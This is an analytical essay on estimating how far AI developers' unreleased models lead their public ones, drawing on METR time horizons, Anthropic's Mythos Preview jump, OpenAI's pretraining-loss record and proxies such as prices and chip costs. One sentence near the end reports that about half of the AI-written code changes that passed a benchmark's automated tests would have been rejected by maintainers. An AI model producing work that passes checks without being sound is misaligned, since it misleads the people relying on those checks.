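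A long wait before release doesn't always mean a large gap in capability. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, redraws the chart of released and unreleased models from METR's study of Anthropic. Two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, which would make the internal model's time horizon only 1.15 times as long as the public model's. dprkay took the pairs to be different checkpoints of the same underlying model. If so, the comparison shows how much better Anthropic's internal checkpoint was than the public one at the time of release, not how far ahead its next generation was.

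The formula also assumes that a given multiple always represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the irregularity was between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters less for current models.

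A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from public benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 530 days at the spring pace, so the choice of tasks can matter more than a year's error in L. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, a given lead means a smaller gain in real research than the formula suggests.

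### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Sometimes a new model scores far above the trend, and outsiders have to work out why. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, scored about 153 on the company's capability index. Mythos Preview, announced 61 days later, scored about 161. At the earlier rate of just under 16 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd therefore described the gain as about six months of progress in two.

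The change in the trend itself is harder to estimate. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores, one for older models and a steeper one for newer models. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) when the steeper line began at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a factor of 4.3) when it began at Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

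Outsiders could not confirm the jump with Epoch AI's index. Todd reports that people outside Anthropic estimated Mythos Preview's score on it and found the model roughly on trend. But a reader of his essay pointed out that these estimators had converted Anthropic's own scores, so this was not a second measurement. Todd thinks part of the difference arose because Anthropic set its scale slightly too high. His best guess is that the rest arose because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's.

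METR's time horizon was not much help either. It had closely followed Anthropic's index, and Todd used that relationship to estimate that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of around 40 hours, though the longest task in METR's test took only 30. METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the 105-day trend predicted about 18 for Mythos Preview. But Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model had nearly reached the top of the test. Even a true horizon of 40 hours for Mythos Preview would have been inside its predecessor's interval.

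### What could cause a jump

Several explanations predict a sudden rise in scores, and they have very different implications for what is going on inside a company.

| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is right | Evidence on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | A higher price, and slower progress once the company can't keep enlarging its runs | The price was about five times higher |
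| Months of withheld progress | Staff had the model long before its release | Wide use by staff began 42 days before the announcement |
| AI speeding up research | Faster growth that lasts, eventually at other developers too | Growth at Anthropic stayed faster, but the company credited people for this jump |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Much smaller gains on tests the developer has never seen | The model also did well in the UK institute's hacking tests |
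| Better test set-ups | Older models improve too when retested with the same software and computing budget | Little public evidence |

The dates are evidence that the jump did not come from withheld progress. A company can create a jump by holding back a finished model for half a year, but Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos Preview only 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. Plotting the model on the day staff got it makes the jump look even steeper. Anthropic may have saved up research ideas for longer than 19 days, but the dates of its models would not show that.

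Mythos Preview looked like progress at three times the usual speed. In spring 2026, Todd thought the most likely explanations were a larger training run, or chance combined with Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index. He doubted that AI was the cause, because it had not made researchers productive enough. Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that AI multiplied researchers' output by about 1.6, which Todd thought would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

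He proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. METR's later study found faster growth that a single jump could not explain. dprkay found that a combination of the two also fit the data quite well, with a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In that case, a bigger training run could have caused the jump, and internal use of the model could have caused some of the faster growth afterwards.

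The blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that doesn't depend on AI helping to develop the models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, he points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't start improving about twice as fast until late 2025. He asks why this isn't simply the same speed-up arriving later at a second company. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since they weren't good enough yet.

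Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, though it notes that developers made several changes within the same few months, including letting models use more computing power to answer. Of the four measures of capability it tested, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

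Epoch AI's scores for the best public models fit nostalgebraist's account, as far as they go. The top score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is about 15 points a year, no faster than the trend Epoch had already found for reasoning models. The best public score therefore did not accelerate while Anthropic was speeding up, at least until the month before Mythos Preview.

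If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's growth should settle at its new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI is speeding up research, the growth rate should keep rising, and it should also rise at other companies whose staff have equally good coding agents. A year of further releases would distinguish these explanations better than any reanalysis of the existing scores. Both could be true, since a company could benefit from reasoning training first and from AI researchers later.

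### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, a record of how well its models predict text before they are trained as assistants. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained that the company had hesitated because competitors could use the figures to see where it stood. He thought getting developers to agree on shared safety measures was more urgent than keeping that information from competitors.

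Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and 50% gives 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text.

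OpenAI measured log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. At that level, a model typically gives the correct next piece of code a probability of about one half.

In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022. The lines meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, progress should have slowed, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power.

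The earlier line is so flat because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though they were almost three years apart. The improvement began with GPT-5.3.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that METR should have considered a mundane explanation first. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up, and used computing power that it had not been able to use well before.

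A backlog like this can produce a sharp break in the trend. Suppose research is always good enough to reduce loss by 0.05 a year, but in two of the first three years the company can't turn it into better models. Loss falls by 0.05 over the three years, or about 0.017 a year. If the company then catches up within nine months, it gets the two lost years of progress plus nine months of normal progress. Loss falls by 0.1375 in those nine months, or about 0.183 a year, which is eleven times the earlier rate even though the pace of research never changed.

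The arithmetic shows only that the effect gw proposes is large enough to explain the fall in loss. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If loss is still falling as fast at the end of 2027, gw's explanation will be much harder to defend.

### What the loss record shows about internal models

OpenAI's chart includes one internal model, which METR left out of its fitted lines. According to Mowshowitz, this model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, the best public model on the chart. This confirms that OpenAI has a stronger base model than any it has released, and it gives outsiders another way to estimate L. Each 0.01 of loss corresponds to about 23 days at the recent pace but 166 days at the old one, so outsiders have to decide which pace will continue before they can convert the gap in loss into a lead in days.

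The record doesn't show who uses the internal model, for what, or under what supervision. It also doesn't show whether AI helped to bring the loss down. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate better methods from bigger training runs. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, but that forecast doesn't establish whether AI contributed to the latest advance.

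The measurement itself is also in doubt. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out data. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov offers some reassurance in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and his main result was nearly the same on each. But OpenAI's training data may have changed in ways that other developers' data did not.

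Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated that across the 19 models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best downloadable models were improving. An outsider who had tracked only OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that the company was barely making progress.

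In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Loss broke sharply from its trend, while Epoch AI's index and METR's MCI did not. Techkoll reports METR's hypothesis, published in a note on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. METR described the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. Until someone explains the mismatch, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls shouldn't be read as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress, inside OpenAI or elsewhere.

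Within two weeks, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describing this as responding in kind. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, had already said he strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's study contained such figures for Anthropic's models, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic released in December some of what it had withheld in early November, after a competitor had published comparable figures.

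Outsiders can't tell from the two curves which company is ahead. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 25%. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, its average loss per token is 0.69, half as large, even though its prediction is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

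### Prices, chips, code and job advertisements

A model's price gives a rough idea of its size. Todd inferred from Mythos Preview's price that it was about five times larger than its predecessors, which supports the explanation that Anthropic did an unusually large training run. But a company also charges more when it is short of chips or has no competition, so a model priced five times higher may not be five times larger.

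The cost of renting chips is even harder to interpret. Todd reports that it used to fall by around 30% a year and then rose by 30% in four months. That could mean AI had become much more useful, but the extra demand could come entirely from customers. Even an exact count of a developer's chips would leave internal use uncertain. If a company doubles its chips and still reserves 10% of them for the models its own researchers use, internal computing power doubles. If it also raises that share to 20%, internal computing power quadruples, but the data centres look the same from outside.

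Code names can show that a model exists before its developer announces it. Brockman's remarks about Spud also gave outsiders a rough date and a reason to expect a large improvement, and the loss record was later consistent with both. But he was promoting a product, and he did not have to mention projects that had failed.

Anyone can inspect who contributed what to public code. An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* separates the contributions of people from those of AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is closer to AI research than most public evidence, but a contest entry shows what a model can do for volunteers on a small project, not what an unreleased model does in a company's private code. Counting contributions can also mislead. METR found in March that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the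 AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests.

Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. If a developer stops hiring junior engineers, its internal models may have taken over their work, or the company may be short of money. An advertisement for someone to supervise hundreds of AI agents would be more specific, but it would describe what the company hopes to do once it has filled the post.
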